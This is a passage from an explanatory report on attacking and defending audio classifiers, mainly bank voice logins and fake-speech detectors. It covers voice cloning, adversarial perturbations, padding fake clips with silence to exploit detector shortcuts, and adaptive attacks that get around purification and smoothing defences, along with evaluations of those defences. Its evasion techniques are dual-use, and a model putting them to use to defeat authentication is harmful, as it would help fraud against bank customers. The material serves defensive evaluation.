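These tests used only audio files and open models. Hwang and colleagues asked two vendors for permission to test commercial systems but did not get it. They expect the results to carry over because commercial systems use similar networks, but a phone caller normally learns only whether the bank has accepted the voice, not the score. The attack is a more direct threat to an app or online service that returns the score, or to a phone that does the comparison itself, since its owner can inspect its memory. The attack also does not include a way to pass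 a liveness check, such as a request to repeat an unexpected phrase.

### Making genuine speech look fake

Fake-speech detectors also make the opposite error, and ordinary sound processing can cause it. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes an automated search for such failures. All three researchers work at Resemble AI, and the detector they tested is the company's own product.

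Their software alters a recording with a chain of everyday changes, such as background noise, echo, MP3 compression or a simulated internet call. It has 35 types of change, with about 110 settings in total. Before querying the detector, it discards any result that a speech recogniser can no longer transcribe well or that no longer resembles the same speaker, so that the search can't succeed by ruining the recording.

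The published run used eight clips, four genuine and four fake, and 17,405 chains of two or three changes. Of these chains, 4,847 passed the quality check. The detector outputs a score from 0 for genuine to 1 for fake, and Müller and colleagues ranked the chains by how far they moved that score. All of the top 100 raised the score of genuine speech. In one, artificial reverberation raised it by 0.78, and compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls, added another 0.21.

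Someone who wants to discredit a real recording could deliberately apply such a chain of processing. A bank should worry more about ordinary customers, because a call from a tiled kitchen over an internet connection goes through much the same processing even when nobody is attacking.

Müller and colleagues conclude that false alarms are the detector's main weakness, but the ranking doesn't fully support this. A fake clip whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.45 would pass as genuine at a threshold of 0.5, yet it would rank far below a genuine clip whose score moved by 0.99. The paper doesn't report how many fake clips passed. There were also only four genuine clips, so the top 100 may be variations on a few successes with the same recording.

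A developer can test its own product more often and more thoroughly than an outsider can, and publishing its failures is useful. But the company chose the clips and withheld the exact settings, so nobody else can repeat the test. The company adds the damaging chains to the detector's training data and then searches again. This is a sensible routine, but the paper doesn't give error rates from before and after retraining, which a buyer should ask for.

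Independent evidence points to the same weakness. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested four open detectors on equal numbers of real and fake clips, so guessing would score 0.5. After compression with Opus or EnCodec, which uses a neural network to compress sound, accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.69. Changing the pitch or speed also greatly reduced accuracy, but MP3 compression left it at 0.97 or more. A tester therefore has to try the formats that the bank's calls pass through. These accuracy figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether the detectors accepted fakes or rejected real speech.

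### What the detector learned instead

One reason fake-speech detectors can fail is that they learn whatever separates the real clips from the fake ones in their training data, including accidental differences that have nothing to do with speech synthesis. Researchers call relying on these accidental differences shortcut learning.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, found that detectors can use the silence around speech as a shortcut. In ASVspoof 2019, a public collection widely used for training, the real and fake clips have different amounts of silence at the start and end. To test whether a detector relied on this difference, they added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake clips without changing the speech.

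The error score combines both kinds of error and is 0 for a perfect detector. For an ordinarily trained detector, it rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. The genuine clips and the threshold stayed the same, so the whole increase came from fakes that now passed as genuine. An attacker could make the same change by waiting a few seconds before playing the fake clip.

Adding a newer collection to the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the new clips had similar differences in silence. The detection cost still rose from 0.006 to about 0.10. Randomly trimming silence during training, along with other changes, made the detector far less sensitive to padding but worse on this test, with a detection cost of 0.20 before any tampering and about 0.30 afterwards. A deployer who sees only the percentage change could easily pick the worse detector.

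Rubio and colleagues also tested the ordinary detector on ASVspoof 2021, which contains speech from the same synthesis systems passed through telephone and internet-call formats. The detection cost rose from 0.004 to 0.302 without any attack. The organisers had trimmed silence from the real clips in this collection, so the shortcut no longer worked. The phone formats also altered the sound.

These two causes need different remedies. Compression for mobile calls raised the detection cost by 81% for the detector that relied on silence and by 68% for the one trained with trimming, so removing the shortcut would not have solved the compression problem. A bank can address compression by training and testing on speech that has passed through its own phone lines. For the shortcut, it can add and remove silence in test recordings and check that the scores barely change.

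### Calls to real banks

Journalists have tested deployed voice logins by calling their own banks. In 2023, Joseph Cox got into his Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice, as he describes in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice*. He had uploaded five minutes of recorded speech to a free cloning service, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

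In late 2024, a BBC reporter used a clone of her voice to pass the voice checks at two other British banks, Santander and Halifax. The clone spoke the phrase "my voice is my password", as she recounts in the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. Santander's automated system had first detected that she was calling from her registered number.

Neither journalist computed a perturbation or needed to see a score. The calls show that a cloned voice could pass the voice checks then in use, but not how often. Both journalists also had things a thief would have to obtain, including a willing speaker and, in the Santander call, the registered phone.

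A bank can measure how often cloned voices pass its identity check by recruiting volunteers, cloning their voices with several services and playing the clones down ordinary phone lines, with and without extra silence. The same volunteers should call in their own voices, using headsets and speakerphones, and from noisy streets. If none of 100 clones passes, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The bank should repeat the test when a new cloning service appears.

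The best-known losses came from deceiving people rather than voice logins. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a synthetic copy of the company's chief financial officer. The same article reports that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate fraud that deceived employees and customers from fraud that deceived classifiers.

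### What banks and regulators have done

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing", as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). He said AI had "fully defeated" it. The bank calls support his concern about voice used alone, but his remark does not measure how today's combined systems perform.

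Banks as a whole still plan to use biometrics, which include faces and fingerprints as well as voices. In a 2026 KPMG survey, 32% of banking leaders said they already used AI-enabled biometrics for payments and access, and 72% planned to within three years, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses*. None of the works named in this section documents a bank withdrawing voice login because of cloning.

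Some vendors now check the voice throughout a call instead of only at login. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection evolving beyond onboarding into continuous financial trust* describes one such product, from IngenID. Continuous checking could catch a thief who takes over after the real customer has logged in, but it also gives the detector more chances to flag an honest caller. So far, the claim that the product works comes only from the vendor.

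Regulators have mostly let banks choose their own security checks. The Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, wrote in September 2026 that federal agencies supervise AI in banking through broad, principles-based frameworks. In Britain, a Halifax customer who could not use voice recognition complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Its decision, *DRN 6253088*, treats the design of security systems as primarily a matter for the bank's commercial judgment. Law enforcement has paid more attention to the fraud itself. In 2026 the FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual report on internet crime, according to U.S. Bank's *BEC and deepfake fraud*.

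### Attempts, scores and a second factor

Limiting attempts works well against attacks that learn from scores. A thief who gets three failures before the account locks collects only 3 of the 50 scores that the one-shot attack needs. Spreading the calls across a hundred accounts doesn't help, because each account has a different voice to learn. The count must not simply reset every night, because at three failures a day an attacker could collect 50 scores in 17 days, though the slower attack's 800 queries would take almost nine months. The limit also has to apply on the bank's server. If the phone does its own checking, a thief who controls it can test recordings without the bank knowing.

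The bank should also return only "accepted" or "rejected", and check that the app doesn't receive the full score in a hidden field. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier attack, Occam, that needs only the decision but takes at least 10,000 queries. Systems such as FraudWhistler address the same group of attacks by trying to detect computed perturbations in the sound itself.

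Neither control does much against a cloned voice, because the attacker may need only one call and may not need to see a score. To stop clones, the bank needs evidence that doesn't come from the voice, such as approval in a banking app on a registered device. If 80% of attack recordings pass both voice checks but the thief has the second factor in 1% of cases, 0.8% of attempts succeed. This assumes the two are independent, which they are not if one stolen phone provides both. A registered phone number is weaker evidence than approval in an app, because callers can sometimes forge the number they appear to call from.

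Asking for a second factor on every call would remove most of the convenience of voice login. A bank can accept the voice alone for low-risk requests, such as hearing a balance, and require the second factor for large transfers, new payees and changes to the registered phone. Phone changes need it because a thief who could register a new phone by voice alone could then use that phone to approve a transfer.

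The bank also has to decide what happens to a caller who fails the voice check. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older customer in New Zealand who could not answer her bank's security questions and lost access to online banking. If the bank makes those questions easier to help such customers, a thief can fail the voice check on purpose and answer them instead.

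## Checking the input and hardening the model

A glass-break detector has only the sound to go on, whereas a bank can ask a caller for a second factor. The detector's maker can process the sound before classifying it, look for signs of tampering, or retrain the classifier. Most of these software defences target computed perturbations. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), an attack of this kind raised an unprotected speaker verifier's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%.

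### Fixed transformations

The simplest defence changes every sound in the same way before classification, to try to disrupt a faint perturbation while leaving the sound recognisable. Resampling from 16,000 samples a second to 8,000 and back removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Quantising rounds each sample to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.01, a sample of 0.537 becomes 0.54, even if an attacker has added 0.001. Compression discards detail that people hardly notice, which is often where a perturbation is found. Mean smoothing averages neighbouring samples, which shrinks a perturbation of +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 to about 0.003.

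Methods such as quantising and downsampling the input run quickly and need no retraining. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) tested several of them on AASIST, a fake-speech detector, with 600 genuine and 600 fake clips. An attack that could change each sample by up to 0.005 raised the equal error rate from 1.17% to 61.92%. A rate above 50% means the detector tends to score the altered fakes as more genuine than real speech. Quantising reduced the rate under attack to 4.08%, and downsampling reduced it to 12.75%. Both methods also raised the error rate on unaltered clips, to 4.08% with quantising and 2.67% with downsampling.

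A transformation can also increase errors. On another detector, Res-TSSDNet, quantising raised the error rate under the Carlini and Wagner attack from 38.47% to 54.29%. Kayhan and Yan explain similar failures on a third detector by noting that a fixed distortion also damages the traces of synthesis, which can outweigh the damage to the perturbation.

All of these attacks were designed without considering the defence. An adaptive attacker who knows about the smoothing can choose a perturbation of +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, which passes through the average unchanged. Rounding is harder to build into the gradient calculation. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the sample. Attackers commonly get around this by applying the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient.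 If the transformation is random, the attacker averages over many random draws, as with the simulated rooms.

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 transformations against both kinds of attacker. For each one, they measured how much it lowered a speaker verifier's similarity score for attacked recordings, then subtracted the drop for genuine ones. A large positive gap means the transformation disrupts attacks much more than it disrupts real speech. The table gives six of their results.

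| Transformation | Gap when the attacker ignores it | Gap when the attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Added white noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Quantising | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Added echo | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |

The negative gaps mean that the adaptive attacks survived smoothing and resampling better than genuine speech did. Testing with only old attacks would have made both defences look worth using. Those attacks were designed without knowledge of the defences, whereas a real attacker can study a product once it is on sale.

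### Comparing scores on altered copies

A defender can also detect a perturbation by its fragility. FraudWhistler scores the caller's recording as usual, then scores eight altered copies. Two copies have added white noise, at SNRs of 1 and 10 dB, and two are quantised to different degrees. The other four have compression, added echo, missing chunks of time or missing bands of frequency.

Suppose a genuine caller scores 0.82, and three altered copies score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75. The average drop is 0.04, and the drops have a range of 0.05. An attacker's recording might score 0.78, but its copies only 0.55, 0.40 and 0.19, for an average drop of 0.40 and a range of 0.36. FraudWhistler passes these differences, along with their variance and maximum, to a one-class classifier. The classifier learns only from genuine recordings, 700 of them here, and flags anything outside their usual pattern, so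 it doesn't need examples of any particular attack.

Wang and colleagues tested FraudWhistler against five types of attack. An undefended speaker verifier withstood 16.6% of the attacks, and adding FraudWhistler raised that to 97.6%. Accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 99.67% to 94.33%. At those rates, if 10 of 7,500 calls to a bank were attacks, the bank would turn away about 425 genuine callers, compared with about 25 without FraudWhistler.

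The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7%, an average over three kinds of speaker recognition, also counts attacks that would have failed anyway. FraudWhistler itself flagged 86% to 94% of the attacked recordings, depending on the task. Some of the playback tests are also weak evidence of how well the defence works, because the undefended systems already resisted at least 95% of attacks when background noise reached 60 dB.

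The running time is also probably higher than reported. Wang and colleagues report that FraudWhistler adds 3.4 milliseconds to a 179-millisecond check. That figure seems to cover making the copies and reaching a decision, but not scoring the copies, which would take about 1.4 seconds if the verifier scored them one after another. FraudWhistler also needs the verifier's scores. A version that used only the verifier's decisions got 31% of genuine recordings right, so a bank can't add FraudWhistler to a product that returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

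An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that keeps the score high on the altered copies as well as the original:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y_{\text{target}}\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i\,L\big(f(d_i(x+\delta)),y_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon .$$

Here $d_i$ is one of the six kinds of distortion, $c_i$ is its weight, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one sample. This attack works only with a louder perturbation. By the time its success rate reached about 75%, the SNR had dropped below 15 dB.

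Wang and colleagues nevertheless give 84% as FraudWhistler's worst-case accuracy against an adaptive attacker. This figure assumes that a person is also listening to the call. Wang's team asked 31 volunteers to judge whether clips had been altered. As the perturbations got louder, the volunteers caught more of them and FraudWhistler caught fewer, and 84% is where the two curves cross. Nobody listens to a call on an automated bank line, so an attacker there can use a louder perturbation and evade FraudWhistler more often. Every clip in the listening test also appears to have been adversarial, so the test doesn't measure how often the volunteers would have judged a genuine caller's speech to be altered.

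FraudWhistler rejects the recordings it flags, which makes sense for a login. In a burglar alarm, rejecting a flagged clip would keep the alarm from sounding, so a burglar could avoid detection by adding noise that makes the score for breaking glass unstable. If the alarm instead sounded for every flagged clip, a prankster could set it off with the same noise.

### Cleaning the sound with a codec

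Purification is meant to restore the sound as it was before the attack. A neural audio codec, a pair of neural networks that compress and rebuild audio, can be used for this. The first network turns a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and the codec replaces that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second codebook encodes the difference between the list and that entry, and each later codebook encodes whatever difference remains. For example, a single number in the list, 0.537, might be approximated as 0.5 from the first codebook plus 0.04 from the second. A codec with few codebooks loses much of the perturbation but also some of the speech, while one with many may preserve both.

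*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs on two speech recognisers. An attack that could change each sample by up to 0.001 raised the word error rate of one recogniser, Whisper, from 5.25% to 38.46%. The neural codecs lowered it to between 9% and 11%, while the older formats MP3 and Opus lowered it only to about 19% or 20%. The other recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, resisted the attack better, with an error rate of 10.06%. On this recogniser, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the rate to about 17%.

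Prescott and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the codec. The first adaptive attack used the common technique of treating the codec as absent when calculating gradients. Its limit on the change to the audio was five times larger, yet Whisper's error rate with the codecs was only about 7%, lower than under the attack that didn't account for them. Knowing more and being allowed a larger change should not make an attacker less effective, so this result suggests a fault in the attack. They found that the attack had indeed made little progress on its own loss.

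Their second adaptive attack handled the codebooks properly. While computing the perturbation, it replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries. If $d_j$ is the distance to entry $j$, its weight is

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-d_j^2/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{-d_\ell^2/\tau}} ,$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives the nearest entry more of the weight. With two entries at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\tau=0.1$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Moving the sound slightly now changes the weights slightly, so the attacker gets a useful gradient.

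This attack caused many more errors on the real codec, especially with few or moderate numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage that moderate numbers had seemed to offer. Prescott and colleagues conclude that how well a codec appears to protect depends on the attack used to test it, and they don't claim that their own attack is the worst possible. That conclusion also applies to alarms, but the error rates don't, because the study tested speech recognition and counted any wrong transcript as a successful attack.

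### Cleaning the sound with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to turn noisy data back into clean data. To purify a sound, the defender first adds noise on purpose:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the sound keeps 95% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. This noise masks a small perturbation. The model then removes the noise in steps and produces a sound close to those it was trained on.

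*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) applied this method to spoken commands and reported up to 20% better accuracy under attack than adversarial training. The tests included adaptive attacks that computed gradients through the whole defence.

Purification is harder to use with fake-speech detectors, because they rely on faint traces of synthesis that a purifier may remove along with the perturbation. In Kayhan and Yan's development tests, AASIST's error rate on unaltered speech was 1.9% when every clip was moderately purified and 6.3% when every clip was strongly purified. Strong purification also made the detector worse under attack.

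Their solution is to apply strong purification only where it seems necessary. The system lightly purifies each clip and measures how far the detector's "genuine" score drops. It flags the clip if the drop exceeds

$$\eta=\mu+\gamma\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drop for clips nobody has attacked, and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the system is. It strongly purifies flagged clips and passes all others to the detector unchanged.

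With this method, AASIST's error rate was 1.83% on unaltered clips and between 2.08% and 5.00% under three attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence. Res-TSSDNet still had error rates of 16% to 21% under attack. Kayhan and Yan tuned the method on other clips attacked in the same three ways, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might cause more errors.

An adaptive attacker can avoid strong purification by keeping the drop just below the threshold. The system flagged 93% of attacked clips when the attacker ignored the defence but only 33% when the attacker accounted for it, and AASIST's error rate rose from 4.25% to 25%. That attack relied on the gradient trick that failed against codecs, so a better attack might raise the error rate further.

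The method is also too slow for a burglar alarm, though not for examining a disputed recording. On a workstation graphics card, it took about 8 seconds for an average unaltered clip and 45 seconds for an attacked one.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. In the work on home alarms, the term meant adding noisy clips to the training set. In its stricter form, the training software attacks the current model at every step and trains it on the results:

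$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the change, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss for the correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

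The earlier toy classifier shows both the benefit and the drawback. It computed $z=3x_1-4x_2-0.8$ and raised an alert when $z$ was above 0. The harmless sound (4, 3) gave −0.8, and an attack of length 0.2 raised it to 0.2. Suppose training changes the constant from −0.8 to −1.2. The same attack then reaches only −0.2 and fails, though an attack of length 0.3 still succeeds. The classifier also now misses a faint real gunshot, whose score falls from 0.3 to −0.1.

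Real training can change every weight, so it doesn't have to make the classifier worse on ordinary sound. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that it substantially improved both robustness to attack and performance on unaltered recordings that differed from the training data. The paper warns that the result may not hold for other sounds, such as those of faulty machines. The earlier training against filter attacks did reduce accuracy slightly.

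Retraining the model adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass. An adaptive attacker computes a new perturbation against the retrained weights, so a proper test must do the same. The attacker can also use changes the training didn't cover, such as a louder perturbation or a filter instead of added noise.

Adding a second defence may not help. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that, in earlier work on images and speech recognition, some transformations gave promising results when combined with adversarial training, even against an attacker with full knowledge. In the image work, though, many combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. A vendor who combines defences therefore needs to test them together.

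### When a beatable defence is still worth using

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can get past it. The table gives AASIST's equal error rates with several of the defences Kayhan and Yan tested, when each attack could change a sample by at most 0.005. The results for adaptive attacks come from a smaller set of 120 genuine and 120 fake clips.

| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker allows for it |
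|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17% | 61.92% | 64.17% |
| Quantising | 4.08% | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| Downsampling | 2.67% | 12.75% | 25.00% |
| Diffusion on every clip | 4.11% | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| Diffusion on flagged clips | 1.83% | 4.25% | 25.00% |

Every defence in the table still helped against the adaptive attack. Simple quantising did best, though it beat the diffusion methods by only about ten fake clips. On another detector, RawGAT-ST, the attack reached only 23% with no defence. Quantising lowered that to 20%, and purifying only flagged clips lowered it to 13%.

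Defences can also make an attack take longer to compute. The adaptive attack on flagged-clip purification ran the defence 160 times for each clip. Light purification alone takes 6 seconds per run, so attacking one clip would take at least 16 minutes on the same graphics card. This might discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of small accounts, but not someone targeting a single large one.

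As the firecracker example showed, the extra effort required of the attacker matters only if there is no easier method. These defences are more useful where other controls have already stopped recordings and clones, or where someone will hear the louder perturbation the attacker now needs.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The defender makes many copies of the sound, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction.

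Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations in one direction. In the worst case, all the copies that would get a different label lie on the far side of a flat boundary in that direction. That boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the centre, where $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $a$ standard deviations and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the attack, the probability of the top label is therefore still at least

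$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The top label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that $\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma$ has to be above 0. The certified radius is therefore

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.01 and $p$ is 0.99. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the radius is 0.0233. After a change of length 0.02, at least 63% of noisy copies still get the original label. After a change of length 0.03, the guaranteed share is only 25%, so the label could change.

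That radius limits the total change to the sound. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so a change spread evenly over them can alter each one by at most 0.0233/√16,000, or about 0.00018. If the sound has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, the change is about 55 dB quieter than the sound.

The certificate therefore gives no guarantee against attacks played through a loudspeaker in the room. Even Yakura and Sakuma's quietest playback attack, at 13.4 dB, had more than a hundred times the amplitude this limit allows. Many file attacks also exceed it, including the Carlini and Wagner attacks on sound classifiers that averaged between 46 and 51 dB.

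More noise would increase the radius, but the classifier has to tolerate it. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) calls tolerance of Gaussian noise the main requirement, and its speaker recogniser was trained further to improve that tolerance. Kayhan and Yan did not retrain AASIST, and smoothing raised its error rate on unaltered speech from 1.17% to 14.42%.

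The number of copies also limits the radius, because the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, used 10,000 copies per clip and allowed a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the estimate can't exceed 0.99931, so the radius can't exceed about $3.2\sigma$. Their median radius equals this maximum at every noise level. Doubling the maximum without adding noise would take tens of billions of copies.

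### Where the noise goes

A certificate covers changes only to the waveform or the spectrogram, whichever the defender adds the noise to. A waveform certificate covers changes to the sound itself, but no simple formula converts a spectrogram certificate's limit into decibels of sound.

With $\sigma=0.02$, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of environmental sounds by adding noise to the spectrogram and 65.53% by adding it to the waveform. The two percentages describe different guarantees, so the higher one could mislead a buyer who compares them directly.

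The limit relative to the signal also depends on the amplitude and length of the audio. With noise of 0.01 in the waveform, their median radius corresponds to about 72 dB below the signal for one-second spoken commands and 79 dB below for five-second environmental sounds. These limits are quieter than the 55 dB in the example above, mainly because the clips had an average amplitude of about 1 instead of 0.1. The five-second clips contain five times as much energy as the one-second clips, so the same radius is 7 dB lower relative to the signal.

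Processing the audio after adding noise can also change the result. When the software clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of spoken commands with a certificate fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The clipping cut off much of the sound, so the total change was about 270 times larger than the noise alone. The certificate was still valid, but it applied to the clipping and classifier together, not to the classifier alone. A buyer should therefore ask where the noise was added, how loud the audio was, what processing followed and how many decibels the radius represents.

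### Bounding the error rate for ordinary changes

Randomised smoothing covers every possible change up to a tiny size. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) consider larger changes that occur at random. They estimate an upper limit on how often background noise, echo or a particular speech generator will make a fake-speech detector err.

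Let $Z$ be the detector's probability for the correct answer after a random change, so that it errs when $Z$ is below one half. For any negative number $t$, the quantity $e^{t(Z-1/2)}$ is greater than 1 whenever the detector errs, and it is never negative. Its average therefore can't be smaller than the error rate:

$$P(Z<\tfrac12)\le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\big].$$

The method estimates this average from thousands of random changes, adds a safety margin and chooses the $t$ that gives the lowest limit. It also estimates the risk that the limit is too low and requires that risk to be tiny, usually below one in a million. The risk estimate relies on an approximation of how much the scores vary.

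In a test of one detector on 300 clips, the method could certify an error rate below 1% for 99% of clips after a low-pass filter, but only for 37% to 39% with background noise at 15 to 30 dB, and for 9% with room echo. For speech from the generator Silero, the upper limit on the error rate was 50%. After further training on a tenth of Silero's clips, the limit fell to 6% on the rest. For the commercial generator ElevenLabs, the limit fell from 33% to 20%.

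These limits apply to random clips, but an attacker can generate many clips and choose among them. At an error rate of 6%, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of twenty independent clips passes. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a high limit may reflect a weak detector or a loose estimate.

A deployer can get a simpler guarantee by counting errors. If the detector makes none on 20,000 random clips, its error rate on such clips is below 0.07%, with the same one-in-a-million risk that this bound is wrong.

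### Which attacks each defence covers

Most of these defences rely on computed perturbations being fragile. A good recording of a gunshot contains the features of a real gunshot, so its score should stay high after a defence adds noise or compresses the audio. A cloned voice should keep its high score in a speaker verifier for the same reason. None of the tests in this section used replayed recordings of real events, so the table combines the results above with inferences from how each method works.

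| Method | Masking noise | Playback | Synthetic speech | Computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations | Only if the noise lies outside the frequencies the classifier needs | No | No, and they may hide traces of synthesis | Yes, but much less against an adaptive attacker |
| Comparing altered copies | May flag the clip but can't recover the event | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker can use a louder perturbation |
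| Purification | Possibly, though denoising gave mixed results on home alarms | No | No, and it may hide traces of synthesis | Yes, but less against an adaptive attacker |
| Training on attacks | For kinds of noise included in training | Possibly, if training includes replayed sound | For a fake-speech detector, if training includes that generator | For sizes and kinds of change included in training |
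| Randomised smoothing | No guarantee at audible levels | No | No | Guaranteed, but only for very faint ones |
| Probabilistic verification (a test, not a defence) | Limits the error rate for random background noise | Not tested | Limits the error rate for a chosen generator | No |

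## Adding independent sensors and detectors

Software defences do little against a good recording of breaking glass. A second sensor can help if it measures something the recording doesn't reproduce, such as the vibration of the pane. The designer then has to decide whether the alarm needs one signal or both. Requiring both leads to fewer false alarms but more missed break-ins, and accepting either one has the opposite effect.

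### Choosing which error to reduce

Suppose an attacker can fool each of two detectors with probability 0.2, whether to force a trigger or to suppress one, and the results are independent. If the system acts only when both detectors fire, the attacker must fool both to force a trigger, so the probability of success falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Fooling either one is enough to suppress a trigger, so that probability rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If either detector can trigger the system alone, the probabilities are 0.36 for forcing a trigger and 0.04 for suppressing one.

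A third detector allows a majority vote. The attacker then has to fool at least two of the three, with probability

$$3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8+0.2^3=0.104 ,$$

for both forced triggers and suppression.

The best voting rule depends on which error is worse. Suppose both kinds of attack are equally common and a missed event is five times as harmful as a false alarm. The probability of a forced trigger plus five times the probability of suppression is 1.84 when both detectors must fire, 0.62 for a two-out-of-three majority, and 0.56 when either of two detectors can fire, so two detectors do slightly better than three. A factory monitoring a dangerous machine might weigh errors this way, while a bank, which loses more from a forced trigger, should require both the voice and the registered device.

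The same calculation applies to accidental errors. The Nest devices detected a third of the breaks in a quiet room. Two such devices with independent errors would detect five breaks in nine if either could trigger the alarm alone, but only one in nine if both had to detect the break.

### When detectors fail together

Two detectors often make the same mistake. If each fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the probability that both fail is

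$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent detectors.

| Rule | Forced trigger, independent | Suppression, independent | Forced trigger, correlation 0.5 | Suppression, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both must fire | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
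| Either can fire | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Two out of three | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The last row assumes that all three detectors behave as a single detector half the time and independently otherwise. As the correlation approaches 1, every rule performs like a single detector.

Two models trained on similar data tend to fail together because their training sets contain the same mislabelled clips and lack the same kinds of sound. They can also learn the same shortcut, such as relying on the silence before a fake voice. Models with the same spectrogram settings discard the same information. Attacks on sound classifiers transferred far more often between such models than to one that used the raw waveform. If both models share a microphone, an attacker can defeat both by covering it.

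A tester can measure the correlation between two detectors' failures by running the same attacks on both. If each detector fails on 20 of 100 attacks and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same attack about 4 times. If both fail on the same attack 12 times, the correlation is 0.5.

### Voting among models that hear the same sound

The cheapest form of redundancy is to run several models on one recording. This can catch a perturbation that an attacker computed for only one of them. The earlier toy classifier computed $z=3x_1-4x_2-0.8$ and raised an alert when $z$ was above 0. Adding (0.12, −0.16) to the harmless sound (4, 3) raised $z$ from −0.8 to 0.2, causing a false alert.

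Suppose a second model computes $4x_1-3x_2-7.8$. Its score also starts at −0.8, and the same change raises it to 0.16, so both models raise a false alert. A model that computes $4x_1+3x_2-25.8$ stays at −0.8 because it responds to a different direction of change, so pairing it with the original model would stop the attack.

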